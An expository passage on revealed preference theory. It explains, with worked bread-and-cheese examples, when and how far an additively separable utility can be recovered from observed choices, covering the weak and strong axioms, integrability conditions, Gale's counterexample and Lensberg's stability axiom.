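# Recovering an additively separable utility from observed choices: revealed preference, integrability and the limits of identification

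## What it means to recover a utility from choices

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose. An observer records what a person bought, at what prices and with how much money. The observer then looks for a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every option, under which the person always chose the highest-numbered option they could afford. The American economist Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938 with *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. It has since grown into what Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, calls a broad programmatic framework, containing several different theories.

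One branch of this work is about recovering a utility that is a sum of separate terms, one for each good, date, possible outcome of a gamble, or step of a long task. Economists like such sums because they can study each term alone and then add the terms together. It is harder to find out whether a person's choices support this assumption and, if so, which sum they support.

### One shopper and a budget line

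A shopper has 12 euros for bread and cheese. Bread costs 2 euros a loaf and cheese 1 euro a piece, and the shop sells any fraction of either. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, so (3, 6) means three loaves and six pieces of cheese. If x₁ is the quantity of bread and x₂ the quantity of cheese, the bundles that use up the money satisfy 2x₁ + x₂ = 12. These bundles form the budget line. The demand function gives the bundle the shopper would choose for every combination of prices and budget, including those the shopper has never faced.

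Suppose the shopper's utility is x₁ times x₂. On this budget line, (2, 8) and (4, 4) each give a utility of 16, while (3, 6) gives 18. No affordable bundle gives more than 18, so the shopper buys (3, 6). A shopper with this utility always spends half the budget on each good. With prices p₁ and p₂ and a budget m, the demand function is x₁ = m/(2p₁) and x₂ = m/(2p₂). Deriving a demand function from a utility is routine calculus. The recovery problem is the reverse, finding the utility from the purchases or from the whole demand function.

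This is possible because prices reveal the shopper's trade-offs. The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the rate at which the chooser would give up one good for a little more of another. At (3, 6), a little more bread raises x₁x₂ at the rate x₂ = 6 and a little more cheese raises it at the rate x₁ = 3, so the shopper would give up two pieces of cheese per loaf of bread. The shop's prices imply the same rate. A shopper willing to give up three pieces per loaf would have kept swapping cheese for bread instead of stopping at (3, 6). So at a smooth interior choice (some of each good in the basket, and no kink in the shopper's tastes) the MRS equals the price ratio, and an observer who assumes that the shopper maximises can read the MRS off the prices.

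A utility is additively separable, or additive for short, if it is a sum of functions that each depend on one good. For bread and cheese, it has the form u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂). The product x₁x₂ does not have this form, but that does not matter for this shopper, for reasons explained after the discussion of consistency.

### The weak axiom

Some purchases fit no sensible utility. The simplest test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a shopper who chooses bundle x when a different bundle y is affordable never chooses y when x is affordable.

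In week 1, the same shopper has a budget of 12 euros, faces prices of 2 euros for bread and 1 euro for cheese, and buys (3, 6). In week 2, bread drops to 1 euro, cheese stays at 1 euro, and the budget is 10 euros. The shopper might then buy either (5, 5) or (1, 9).

| Bundle (bread, cheese) | Cost in week 1, budget 12 | Cost in week 2, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 12 | 9 |
| (5, 5) | 15 | 10 |
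| (1, 9) | 11 | 10 |

Buying (5, 5) in week 2 satisfies the axiom. The shopper passes over (3, 6), which costs only 9 euros that week, but this doesn't reverse the week 1 choice, because (5, 5) cost 15 euros then and the shopper had only 12. Buying (1, 9) in week 2 violates the axiom, because the shopper took (3, 6) in week 1 when (1, 9) was affordable at 11 euros, then took (1, 9) in week 2 when (3, 6) was affordable at 9.

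Samuelson (1970) wrote the test as two ratios in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*. The first ratio is the cost of the second week's bundle at the first week's prices, divided by what the shopper spent in the first week. The second ratio is the same with the weeks exchanged. If the shopper is a maximiser, the ratios can never both be below one. For (3, 6) and (1, 9) they are 11/12 and 9/10, so the choices fail the test. For (3, 6) and (5, 5) they are 15/12 and 9/10, so the choices pass.

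No utility can explain the violating pair if more of both goods is always better. In week 1 the shopper could have bought (1, 9) and had a euro left for a little extra of each good, so (3, 6) must have a strictly higher utility than (1, 9). In week 2 the shopper could have bought (3, 6) and again had a euro left, so (1, 9) must also have a strictly higher utility than (3, 6), which is a contradiction.

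The assumption that more is better matters here because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a constant utility fits any purchases, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. An observer therefore learns nothing from finding that some utility fits until they specify what kind of utility would count.

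A second assumption is that the shopper's tastes did not change between the two weeks. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, lists this among the assumptions economists add to the axioms of preference, along with the assumption that preferences do not depend on how someone frames the options. He also insists that the description of an option include everything that matters to the agent, so beer after mowing the lawn and beer with breakfast are different options. If a shopper buys (1, 9) in week 2, we cannot tell from the two receipts whether they are inconsistent, have lost their taste for bread, or are expecting guests who like cheese.

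The weak axiom only compares choices in pairs, so with more than two goods a shopper can satisfy it and still reveal preferences that form a cycle over three or more bundles. It also rules out the harmless case of a shopper who faces the same budget line twice and picks different bundles because both are equally good. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) presents two related axioms alongside the weak axiom to deal with these cases. The strong axiom covers chains of choices of any length, and the generalised axiom (GARP) also covers chains but allows ties.

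### One ranking, many utilities

The utility log x₁ + log x₂ leads to the same choices as x₁x₂ on every budget line, as long as we keep to bundles with some of each good so that the logarithms exist. It is the logarithm of x₁x₂, and a larger number has a larger logarithm, so both functions rank bundles in the same order. On the original budget line, the scores of (2, 8), (3, 6) and (4, 4) change from 16, 18 and 16 to about 2.77, 2.89 and 2.77, and (3, 6) still scores highest. Any increasing transformation of a utility leaves choices unchanged in this way, because a maximiser's choice depends only on how the utility orders the bundles.

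The MRS does not change either. For the sum of logs, extra bread adds utility at the rate 1/x₁ and extra cheese at the rate 1/x₂, so the ratio is x₂/x₁, the same as for the product. In general, the transformation multiplies both rates by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

Hausman illustrates ordinal utility by imagining someone who writes the options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line, and then numbers the lines in any way that increases going up. Every such numbering is an ordinal utility, which carries only a ranking. Hausman calls utility an indicator of where an option sits in that ranking, so on this view it is not a substance that goods contain and shoppers collect.

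An increasing transformation of an additive utility need not be additive. The lecture notes *Homotheticity and Separability* (2023) give the example of x₁ + x₂, which is additive. Its square ranks all bundles the same way but cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Additivity is therefore a property of particular representations of a ranking, and a ranking counts as additive if at least one of its representations is. The bread-and-cheese shopper's ranking is additive because the sum of the logs of the two quantities represents it as well as their product does.

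The logarithm was not a lucky guess. A smooth utility is additive exactly when the extra utility from a little more bread does not depend on the amount of cheese, or in calculus terms when the cross-derivative is zero. For u = x₁x₂ the cross-derivative is 1. Now look for an increasing function φ that makes the cross-derivative of φ(u) zero. Working it out gives the condition

φ″(u)·u + φ′(u) = 0,

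which means that φ′(u) = C/u for some constant C, and so φ(u) = C log u + D, with C positive. Every smooth additive version of this shopper's ranking is therefore log x₁ + log x₂, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another.

The same holds well beyond this example. *Homotheticity and Separability* shows that if two additive utilities represent the same ranking and one is a smooth transformation of the other, they differ only by rescaling and shifting, provided at least two goods matter to the chooser. (If only bread matters, x₁ and x₁² are both additive.) With two or more such goods, an additive utility is cardinal, meaning that ratios of utility differences are the same whichever additive version is used. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise give different numbers but the same ratio between two temperature rises. With log x₁ + log x₂, going from one loaf to two adds as much as going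 from two to four, and rescaling or shifting does not change that. With x₁x₂ and one piece of cheese, the second step adds twice as much as the first. Both functions predict the same purchases on every budget line, so preferring the first comparison to the second depends on the decision to use an additive form, which the purchases are consistent with but do not require.

Some rankings have no additive form. If we add a third good, wine (x₃), and the utility is x₁x₂ + x₃, the MRS between bread and wine is x₂, the quantity of cheese. In an additive utility, the MRS between two goods depends only on the quantities of those two goods. Relabelling never changes an MRS, so no relabelling can turn x₁x₂ + x₃ into a sum of separate terms. This check needs a third good whose quantity could affect the MRS. With only two goods, additivity still restricts choice, but less visibly.

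### Existence, uniqueness and meaning

Recovering a utility from a set of choices can go wrong in several places, so it helps to separate three questions: whether any utility of the required kind fits the choices, how far that utility is unique, and whether it measures what the chooser values.

The weak axiom rules out direct reversals in choice, but a utility requires a single ranking consistent with every choice. In *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, Da Silva and Bonini (2026) distinguish these two conditions from each other and from a third case, in which a coherent ranking exists but the data do not determine which one it is. An additive utility requires still stronger conditions. Terje Lensberg's construction builds its separate terms from price ratios, provided the consumer's choices are suitably consistent.

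Uniqueness is where small datasets do badly. Go back to the consistent shopper, who bought (3, 6) in week 1 and (5, 5) in week 2. The utility log x₁ + log x₂ explains both purchases. So does this one:

7x₁ − 225/x₁ + 16x₂.

It is additive, it increases in both goods, and its MRS is 2 at (3, 6) and 1 at (5, 5), as the two price ratios require. But the two utilities rank some bundles the shopper never bought differently. The sum of logs puts ten loaves and one piece of cheese below (3, 6), since 10 × 1 is less than 3 × 6, while the other utility puts that bundle above (3, 6), at 63.5 against 42. Because the rankings differ, neither utility is a relabelling of the other. Even with additivity required, the two purchases are too few to determine the shopper's ranking.

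Identification is the extent to which the data and assumptions leave only one candidate, up to stated harmless changes such as rescaling. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) applies a strict version to single comparisons. It assumes that the chooser's preference is convex, roughly that mixtures are no worse than extremes, and treats x as identified as better than y only if every convex preference that fits the data ranks x above y. By that standard, the two receipts are enough to identify (5, 5) as better than (3, 6), but not to rank (3, 6) against (10, 1). More purchases would rule out more candidates, but even the complete demand function could not determine a single set of utility numbers, since x₁x₂ and its logarithm have the same demand function.

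Even if the other two questions had perfect answers, we would still have to ask what the utility measures. In Hausman's example, a person prefers x to y and has both available, but picks y because they wrongly believe x is not on offer. Similarly, if a shopper buys bread because they think the cheese has sold out, the purchase reflects that belief as much as a taste for bread. Mistakes can also be regular enough for the choices to pass every consistency test. In addition, people often want goods only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A utility over wood and bricks can predict the purchase without including the reason for it.

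### What the programme hoped to do without

Samuelson would have thought this last question the wrong one to ask, at least in 1938. Earlier economists had largely taken utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure it accurately and that economists should keep to rankings, and in 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen argued for dropping cardinal utility altogether. Samuelson's paper opens by listing the assumptions that the theory of choice had dropped, including measurability and "the assumption of independence of utilities", an older name for additivity. Economists had therefore already learned to do without the additive form when revealed preference began, and anyone who brings it back needs to justify it.

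Samuelson thought earlier economists had not gone far enough in removing introspection from utility theory. He argued that if economists cannot learn how utility behaves through introspection, they cannot use it to justify claims about the slopes of indifference curves (the curves that join equally good bundles) either. He proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed him, and most still treat preferences as mental states.

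Samuelson said in 1970 that the test came out of an argument with one of his teachers, Gottfried Haberler, who objected to his assuming that indifference curves are convex. Samuelson replied that if they were not, the index numbers in Haberler's own doctoral thesis were no good. On reflection he saw that his reply gave a way to refute maximisation from two observed situations. In 1948 he extended the idea, arguing that an observer could work out a shopper's preferences by comparing what different bundles cost at different prices, provided the shopper's choices were consistent.

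For more than two goods, Samuelson suspected that ruling out longer chains of contradictory choices would guarantee that a utility function could explain them. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left the conjecture out of the published paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, in his first venture into economics. The theory had been meant to eliminate utility, but his proof established exactly when economists can use it. Alan Isaac, in lecture notes from 2008, states that a demand function obeys Houthakker's strong axiom if and only if well-behaved preferences could have generated it.

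## A known demand function: when choices fit together into a utility

Two receipts were too few to show whether the bread-and-cheese shopper prefers (3, 6) to ten loaves and one piece of cheese. We now suppose that the observer knows the whole demand function. Nobody has this much data, since it amounts to infinitely many purchases. The assumption is still useful because anything that cannot be determined from the whole demand function will stay undetermined however many receipts the observer collects.

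### Two goods

The observer first turns the demand function round and asks at which prices the shopper would buy a given bundle. This shopper always spends half the budget on each good, so p₁x₁ = p₂x₂, and therefore

p₁/p₂ = x₂/x₁.

This ratio is the MRS, so it gives the slope of the indifference curve at every bundle. If the shopper gains a little bread, dx₁, and stays on the same curve, cheese must change by dx₂ = −(x₂/x₁)dx₁. Rearranging gives dx₁/x₁ + dx₂/x₂ = 0, and integrating gives log x₁ + log x₂ = constant, or x₁x₂ = constant. The curve through (3, 6) is x₁x₂ = 18. The bundle (10, 1) lies on the lower curve x₁x₂ = 10, so the shopper prefers (3, 6).

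We can also approximate the indifference curve without calculus by taking small steps. At (3, 6) a loaf is worth two pieces of cheese, so adding 0.1 of a loaf and removing 0.2 of a piece of cheese leads to (3.1, 5.8), where the product is 17.98. Smaller steps keep the product closer to 18, its value at (3, 6).

The observer still has to assign a number to each indifference curve. Yuhki Hosoya's *On Measuring Utility from Demand* (2009) does this with a reference basket. The observer follows the indifference curve from a bundle until it reaches some multiple of the basket, and that multiple is the bundle's utility. If the basket is one loaf and one piece of cheese, (3, 6) has a utility of √18, or about 4.24, and (10, 1) has a utility of √10, or about 3.16. The resulting utility function, √(x₁x₂), is another relabelling of the same ranking.

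With two goods, any reasonably smooth rule that assigns a slope to every bundle can be integrated into indifference curves, but the curves may bend the wrong way. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) gives the example of a chooser whose supporting prices are proportional to the chosen bundle, so that p₁/p₂ = x₁/x₂. The slopes integrate to arcs of circles, x₁² + x₂² = constant, and the point where an arc touches a budget line has the lowest utility on that line. These choices violate the weak axiom: at prices (2, 1) the chooser takes (2, 1) for 5 euros when (1, 2) costs 4, and at prices (1, 2) takes (1, 2) for 5 euros when (2, 1) costs 4.

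Rose proved in 1958 that with two goods, the weak axiom implies the strong axiom. The strong axiom forbids cycles of any length, in which the shopper chooses bundle 1 over an affordable bundle 2, bundle 2 over an affordable bundle 3, and so on back to bundle 1. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock give an elementary argument for Rose's result in *Transitivity of preferences*.

In a cycle of three purchases, the shopper chose bundle 1 when bundle 2 was affordable, bundle 2 when bundle 3 was affordable, and bundle 3 when bundle 1 was affordable. Dividing each price list by that week's budget makes every chosen bundle cost 1 at its own prices. With two goods, the price lists are points in a plane, and one of any three points always lies below or above some weighted average of the other two, good by good. Suppose list 1 lies below an average of lists 2 and 3. Bundle 3 costs at most 1 at list 2 and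 exactly 1 at list 3, so it costs at most 1 at the average and therefore at most 1 at list 1. This means the shopper chose bundle 1 when bundle 3 was affordable, and bundle 3 when bundle 1 was affordable, which violates the weak axiom. If list 1 lies above the average, a similar calculation also finds a reversal, and longer cycles can be shortened in the same way.

### Three goods

The argument fails once wine is added, because three points in space need not line up like this. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a small example by Keiding and Tvede. In each of three weeks the shopper spends 22 euros and buys the bundle whose cost is in bold.

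| Bundle (bread, cheese, wine) | Week 1, prices (4, 1, 5) | Week 2, prices (5, 4, 1) | Week 3, prices (1, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | **22** | 25 | 13 |
| (1, 4, 1) | 13 | **22** | 25 |
| (1, 1, 4) | 25 | 13 | **22** |

The shopper chooses the first bundle over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, so no utility under which more is better fits all three purchases. This is true even though the choices from any two weeks don't contradict each other.

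With a whole demand function, the same trouble appears in the local trade-off rates. Write p(x) for the prices at which the shopper would buy bundle x. If a smooth utility u lies behind the choices, its rates of increase in the three goods must be proportional to these prices at every bundle, which means that p = μ∇u for some positive function μ. The curl of a field measures how it rotates around a point:

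curl p = (∂p₃/∂x₂ − ∂p₂/∂x₃, ∂p₁/∂x₃ − ∂p₃/∂x₁, ∂p₂/∂x₁ − ∂p₁/∂x₂).

For p = μ∇u the curl works out as ∇μ × ∇u. This is perpendicular to ∇u, and so to p. A smooth utility therefore requires

p · curl p = 0

at every bundle. Conversely, a theorem of Frobenius guarantees that if a smooth price field meets this condition, a utility exists at least in the neighbourhood of each bundle.

The field p = (1 + x₃, 1 + x₁, 1 + x₂) fails the test. Its curl is (1, 1, 1), so p · curl p = 3 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is positive at every bundle. To see what this means for the shopper, start with one loaf, one piece of cheese and four glasses of wine. Let the shopper trade bread and cheese against wine in tiny steps, always at the rate that leaves them indifferent. Integrating the rates gives these holdings:

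| After this trade | Bread | Cheese | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Buy a loaf | 2 | 1 | 2.03 |
| Buy a piece of cheese | 2 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Sell a loaf | 1 | 2 | 1.53 |
| Sell a piece of cheese | 1 | 1 | 2.35 |

The shopper has accepted every trade as fair and lost 1.65 glasses of wine. If more wine is better, no utility can assign the same number to the first and last rows. In 1950 Samuelson described such a consumer as "easily cheated".

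In 1946, Jean Ville had turned a similar idea into an axiom that forbids any closed path on which the chooser sees every small step as an improvement. The wine trades almost form such a path. If each trade is improved slightly so that the shopper strictly gains from it, then returning the missing wine to the shopper, which is also a gain, brings the shopper back to the start. For smooth price fields, Ville's axiom is equivalent to p · curl p = 0.

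With two goods, every field satisfies Ville's axiom. Hosoya proves that with three or more, the fields that satisfy it are "nowhere dense", which means roughly that a suitable small change to any such field produces one that violates the axiom. An economist who writes down a utility function for three goods is therefore assuming a lot. The result doesn't show that people are badly inconsistent, though, because a field can violate the axiom by a tiny amount and produce only tiny losses.

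### Gale's demand function

The field in the wine example also breaks the weak axiom at some bundles, so it leaves open whether a whole demand function could obey the weak axiom everywhere and still have no utility. In the 1950s several economists argued that the weak axiom was enough. David Gale answered them in 1960 with a demand function for three goods. Up to a common scale factor, its supporting prices at a bundle with some of every good are

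p = (9x₁ + 12x₂ + 16x₃, 16x₁ + 9x₂ + 12x₃, 12x₁ + 16x₂ + 9x₃).

The curl of this field is (4, 4, 4), so p · curl p is 148(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which is never zero. Yet the demand function satisfies the weak axiom.

In *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory*, Hosoya (2022) points out a gap in Gale's reasoning. The failed curl condition excludes a smooth utility, but a ranking of bundles might exist without one. Gale had the means to close the gap, because he had also found an explicit chain of purchases:

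| Prices | Budget | Chosen bundle | Cost of the next bundle in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 16, 12) | 9 | (1, 0, 0) | 9 |
| (340, 440, 330) | 303 | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | 300 |
| (410, 400, 300) | 303 | (0.3, 0, 0.6) | 300 |
| (16, 12, 9) | 9 | (0, 0, 1) | – |

The chain ranks one unit of good 1 above one unit of good 3. The demand function keeps the same form when the goods are relabeled in rotation, so similar chains rank one unit of good 3 above one of good 2, and one of good 2 above one of good 1. After nine steps the shopper has revealed a preference for one unit of good 1 over itself, which is impossible under any transitive ranking, smooth or not.

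Testing for somewhat longer cycles does not solve the problem either. Peters and Wakker (1996) describe Wayne Shafer's finding that, with three goods, a demand function's shortest cycle can be as long as one likes. But Cherchye and colleagues show that, even with more than two goods, the weak axiom still implies the strong one if the price lists can only vary within a two-dimensional plane. This happens, for example, if wine always costs three times as much as cheese, since the two then behave as a single good.

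### From the strong axiom to a ranking

One way to guarantee a utility is to rule out all the cycles directly. Houthakker took this approach in his 1950 theorem, but Hosoya reads the proof as tacitly assuming a differentiable utility. Marcel Richter removed this doubt in 1966 by proving that a rule choosing one affordable bundle from every budget maximises some complete and transitive ranking if and only if it satisfies the strong axiom. The rule need not be smooth or even continuous.

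The strong axiom is necessary because a cycle of choices would rank a bundle above itself. It is sufficient because, without cycles, the chains of choices form a consistent partial ranking, which can be extended to the pairs of bundles that no chain connects. But Richter's theorem establishes only that a ranking exists, and some rankings are too irregular for any utility function to represent. Hirofumi Uzawa had shown in 1959 that the strong axiom yields a continuous ranking, and hence a continuous utility, if the shopper spends the whole budget, chooses every non-zero bundle at some prices, and does not change their purchases too abruptly as the budget changes.

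### From price responses to a utility

The strong axiom covers infinitely many possible chains, which makes it awkward to check on a formula. The alternative is to look at how demand responds to small price changes. The Slutsky matrix has the entries

sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + fⱼ · ∂fᵢ/∂m,

where fᵢ is the demand for good i. Each entry gives the change in demand for good i when the price of good j rises and the budget rises just enough to keep the old bundle affordable. Take the shopper who buys (3, 6) at prices (2, 1) with 12 euros. If cheese goes up by 10 cents and the shopper gets 60 cents in compensation, they buy 3.15 loaves instead of 3. If bread goes up by 10 cents instead, with 30 cents in compensation, they buy 6.15 pieces of cheese instead of 6. Both cross-effects are 0.15, so the matrix is symmetric here.

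With two goods, symmetry always holds, provided the shopper spends the whole budget and only relative prices matter. With three or more, it can fail, and requiring it rules out cycles. A second condition, negative semidefiniteness, requires that after a small compensated price change, quantities on balance move against prices or do not move at all. This is the differential form of the weak axiom. *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom, 1976) shows that the condition is equivalent, for smooth demand, to a slightly relaxed weak axiom, which allows a reversal only if each bundle, at the prices where the other was chosen, costs exactly the budget available there.

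Leonid Hurwicz and Uzawa showed in 1971 that the two conditions together, with some regularity assumptions, are enough to construct a utility. Their construction uses the expenditure function E(q), the smallest budget that would keep the shopper as well off as before at new prices q. If bread becomes a cent dearer, this budget rises by about a cent for every loaf the shopper buys, so E must satisfy

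∂E/∂qᵢ = fᵢ(q, E).

For the bread-and-cheese shopper, the equations are ∂E/∂q₁ = E/(2q₁) and ∂E/∂q₂ = E/(2q₂), whose solution is E = C√(q₁q₂). The shopper buys (3, 6) with 12 euros at prices (2, 1), so C = 12/√2, or about 8.49. At reference prices of one euro for each good, that bundle is worth 8.49 euros. Repeating the calculation for other bundles gives the utility 2√(x₁x₂), which again ranks bundles in the same order as x₁x₂.

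In this construction, symmetry ensures that the compensation does not depend on the order of the price changes. Without it, raising the price of bread and then of cheese would require a different budget from raising them in the reverse order, so being "as well off as before" would have no definite cost. Negative semidefiniteness ensures that E is concave, as it must be because a shopper who can switch to cheaper goods never needs more compensation than one who keeps buying the old bundle.

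An observer who starts from the price field p(x) can use the Antonelli matrix, which Giovanni Antonelli's 1886 work anticipated. Its entries give the rate at which the value of one good, measured in a reference good, changes as the chooser acquires another good and pays for it in the reference good. In the wine example at (1, 1, 1), with wine as the reference good, a little more cheese lowers the value of bread at a rate of 1, while a little more bread raises the value of cheese at a rate of ½. For a utility to exist, these two rates would have to be equal. The matrix is symmetric exactly when p · curl p = 0.

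The wine example also fails negative semidefiniteness, which is a separate condition. At (1, 1, 9) the prices are (10, 2, 2), so the shopper should be indifferent to giving up 0.4 of a loaf for a piece of cheese and a glass of wine. But as soon as the shopper starts this swap, the rates at which they are willing to trade shift in its favour, so they want to continue and would not have stopped at (1, 1, 9).

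### Demand with kinks

These tests use derivatives, but ordinary demand functions can have kinks. Suppose a shopper has utility √x₁ + x₂, and bread costs 1 euro and cheese 2 euros. The shopper spends the first euro on bread and every further euro on cheese, so demand has a kink at a budget of 1 euro. Hosoya (2024), in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, replaces differentiability with the weaker requirement that demand be locally Lipschitz. This means that, within any bounded range of prices and budgets that stays away from zero, the chosen bundle changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in prices and budget.

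A locally Lipschitz demand function is differentiable almost everywhere, so its Slutsky matrix exists almost everywhere. If the shopper also spends the whole budget, Hosoya proves that the demand function comes from a ranking if and only if this matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite almost everywhere. Hosoya constructs the utility by moving prices along a straight line to the reference prices and adjusting the budget on the way. For the shopper with the kink, this gives √x₁ + x₂ − ¼ when √x₁ + x₂ is at least ½, and (√x₁ + x₂)² below that. The two pieces join up, and the resulting utility gives the same ranking as the additive utility √x₁ + x₂ but is not itself additive.

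Dropping the smoothness assumption also matters for estimation, because smooth estimates can converge to a demand function with kinks. Hosoya shows that, under further conditions that keep the limit well behaved, the recovered utilities approach the true utility for bundles with some of every good as the estimated demand functions approach the true one.

This still requires estimates of one person's demand. Surveys often record what different people bought at each price list and income, without following anyone from one price list to the next. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (2025) concludes that such data cannot be used to test whether symmetry holds even on average.

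### How many rankings fit?

Even when a utility exists, the ranking of bundles may not be unique. Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1977 that two continuous utilities that rank bundles differently can generate the same continuous demand function. This can happen because a differential equation may have several solutions from the same starting point if the rate of change itself varies too abruptly. For example, y′ = 3y^(2/3) with y = 0 at time 0 has the solutions y = 0 and y = t³. Similarly, if there is no limit to how sharply purchases respond to tiny changes in the budget, the compensation equations can have several solutions, in which case the observer cannot tell which bundles are equally good.

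Mas-Colell's remedy was a Lipschitz condition on income. Within any bounded range, a change in the budget at given prices changes the chosen bundle by at most a fixed multiple of the budget change. *Recoverability revisited* (Hosoya 2020) proves that with this condition and a wide enough range of chosen bundles, exactly one upper semicontinuous preference fits the demand function. Upper semicontinuity means that if a sequence of bundles at least as good as x converges, its limit is also at least as good as x.

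Both of the other requirements are needed. The range matters, for example, when a shopper always buys as many loaves as pieces of cheese. The utility min(x₁, x₂) explains this, but so does min(x₁, x₂) − |x₁ − x₂|, in which any surplus of one good lowers utility. The first ranks one loaf and five pieces of cheese above half a loaf and half a piece of cheese, while the second ranks them below. The shopper never buys an unequal bundle, so we cannot tell from the demand function which ranking is right.

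Continuity matters because it rules out some ways of breaking ties. The original shopper is indifferent between (3, 6) and (6, 3). We could break all such ties in favour of the bundle with more bread, as Hosoya (2009) does. Every purchase would stay the same, because any budget that can buy both bundles can also buy (4.5, 4.5), which is better than either. But the new ranking is not upper semicontinuous, because it puts (6, 3) above (3, 6) but below any bundle with six pieces of cheese and slightly more than three loaves, such as (3.001, 6). No purchase could show which ranking is right, so an observer who rejects the new one is relying on an assumption about preferences.

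### What a weak-axiom chooser maximises

Gale's chooser has no utility, but their choices are not arbitrary. Quah (2000), in *Weak Axiomatic Demand Theory*, constructs something they maximise. Let Q(x) be the price list at which they would buy x with a budget of 1, and suppose there is exactly one such list for each bundle. Define

S(x, y) = y·Q(x) − x·Q(y),

and say that the chooser prefers y to x when S(x, y) is positive. The formula compares what y would cost at x's prices with what x would cost at y's prices. If the chooser buys y when a different bundle x is affordable, x costs at most 1 at y's prices. By the weak axiom, y costs more than 1 at x's prices. So S(x, y) is positive, and the chosen bundle beats every other affordable bundle in a pairwise comparison.

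These comparisons need not form a ranking. In the three-week example, the formula gives each bundle a score of 12/22 against the one it beats, as in rock, paper, scissors. S is defined on pairs of bundles, so it is not a utility, which assigns a number to each bundle. For smooth demand, Hosoya's 2009 method of tracing indifference curves works under the weak axiom alone. The preference it produces is transitive among bundles that lie in one plane through the origin, so any cycle must include bundles that do not all lie in one such plane.

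Such preferences may describe groups better than individuals. Quah notes that even if every shopper maximises a utility, their total demand need not behave like one maximiser's demand, and that it satisfies the weak axiom under much less restrictive conditions than the strong one. Aguiar and colleagues apply a similar idea within one person. They show that a finite set of purchases passes a version of the weak axiom that allows ties exactly when an asymmetric preference function fits it. Such a function never ranks two bundles both ways and always ranks more of a good above less. They interpret it as several "selves", each with its own utility, who settle each comparison by a rule such as majority voting. On some budgets, however, every affordable bundle may rank below another affordable one, and then the model does not predict what the person will buy.

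## A shopper who budgets in stages: building an additive utility from price ratios

Gale's example showed that the weak axiom does not guarantee a utility once there are three goods. Adding Slutsky symmetry is enough, but symmetry is a condition on derivatives and does not guarantee that the utility is additive. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, used a condition that resembles how many people budget: they decide how much to spend on food, then divide that money between bread and cheese without considering other goods. If a shopper can budget this way for every group of goods, and also meets some milder requirements, the choices come from an additive utility. The proof builds that utility term by term from price ratios.

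### Goods and people

Lensberg was writing about groups rather than shoppers. He asked how several people should settle on one list of utility levels out of all the lists they could achieve together, as when firms share the profits of a joint venture. The same mathematics covers both cases:

| Shopper | Group |
|---|---|
| Goods | People |
| Bundle | List of utility levels, one for each person |
| Budget set | Set of feasible lists |
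| Demand function | Solution: a rule that picks one list from every feasible set |
| Spends the whole budget | Never picks a list if another would give someone more and nobody less |

The last row is Pareto optimality. The feasible sets must be convex, closed and bounded, people must be free to throw utility away, and at least one feasible list must give everyone a positive amount. Budget sets are the special case with a flat frontier. The best-known solution, proposed by John Nash in 1950, maximises the product of the utility levels. On a budget set for two goods, it gives the same choices as the utility of the bread-and-cheese shopper, x₁x₂.

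The set of goods or people can vary, so the observer knows what the shopper would buy if the shop sold bread, cheese and wine, and also if it sold only two of these. Lensberg imposes the axioms of Pareto optimality, continuity and stability on such choices. Continuity requires similar feasible sets to lead to similar choices, and stability links choices over different sets of goods.

Suppose a shopper has 8 euros and buys two loaves of bread at 1 euro each, four pieces of cheese at 1 euro each and one glass of wine at 2 euros. Now suppose the shopper keeps the wine, gets back the 6 euros spent on bread and cheese, and spends them on those two goods again at the same prices. A stable shopper buys the same amounts as before. They would also repeat their purchases with the 4 euros for bread and wine, or with the 6 euros for cheese and wine. This condition is strong because how the shopper divides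 6 euros between bread and cheese cannot depend on how much wine they have at home.

Lensberg illustrates the group version with a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who build a house and let an arbiter divide the payment. The bricklayer finishes first, takes his share and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start unless he gets more of the remaining money. If the arbiter agrees, his way of dividing money is unstable, because he divides the same remainder differently once the bricklayer has gone.

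The idea goes back to John Harsanyi, who in 1959 used a version restricted to pairs, now called bilateral stability. Thomson (2011) calls the general property consistency in *Consistency and its converse*, and notes that the Nash solution has it but a rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky does not. The rival solution gives people utility in proportion to the most each could get. Suppose three people share 3 units of utility, and the first can enjoy at most 1 unit. The most they could get is 1, 3 and 3, so they receive 3/7, 9/7 and 9/7. If the third person leaves with 9/7, the other two have 12/7 to share, and the most they could get is now 1 and 12/7. The rule then raises the first person's share from 3/7 (about 0.43) to about 0.63. The Nash solution gives everyone 1 unit before and after the third person leaves.

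### What budgeting in stages involves

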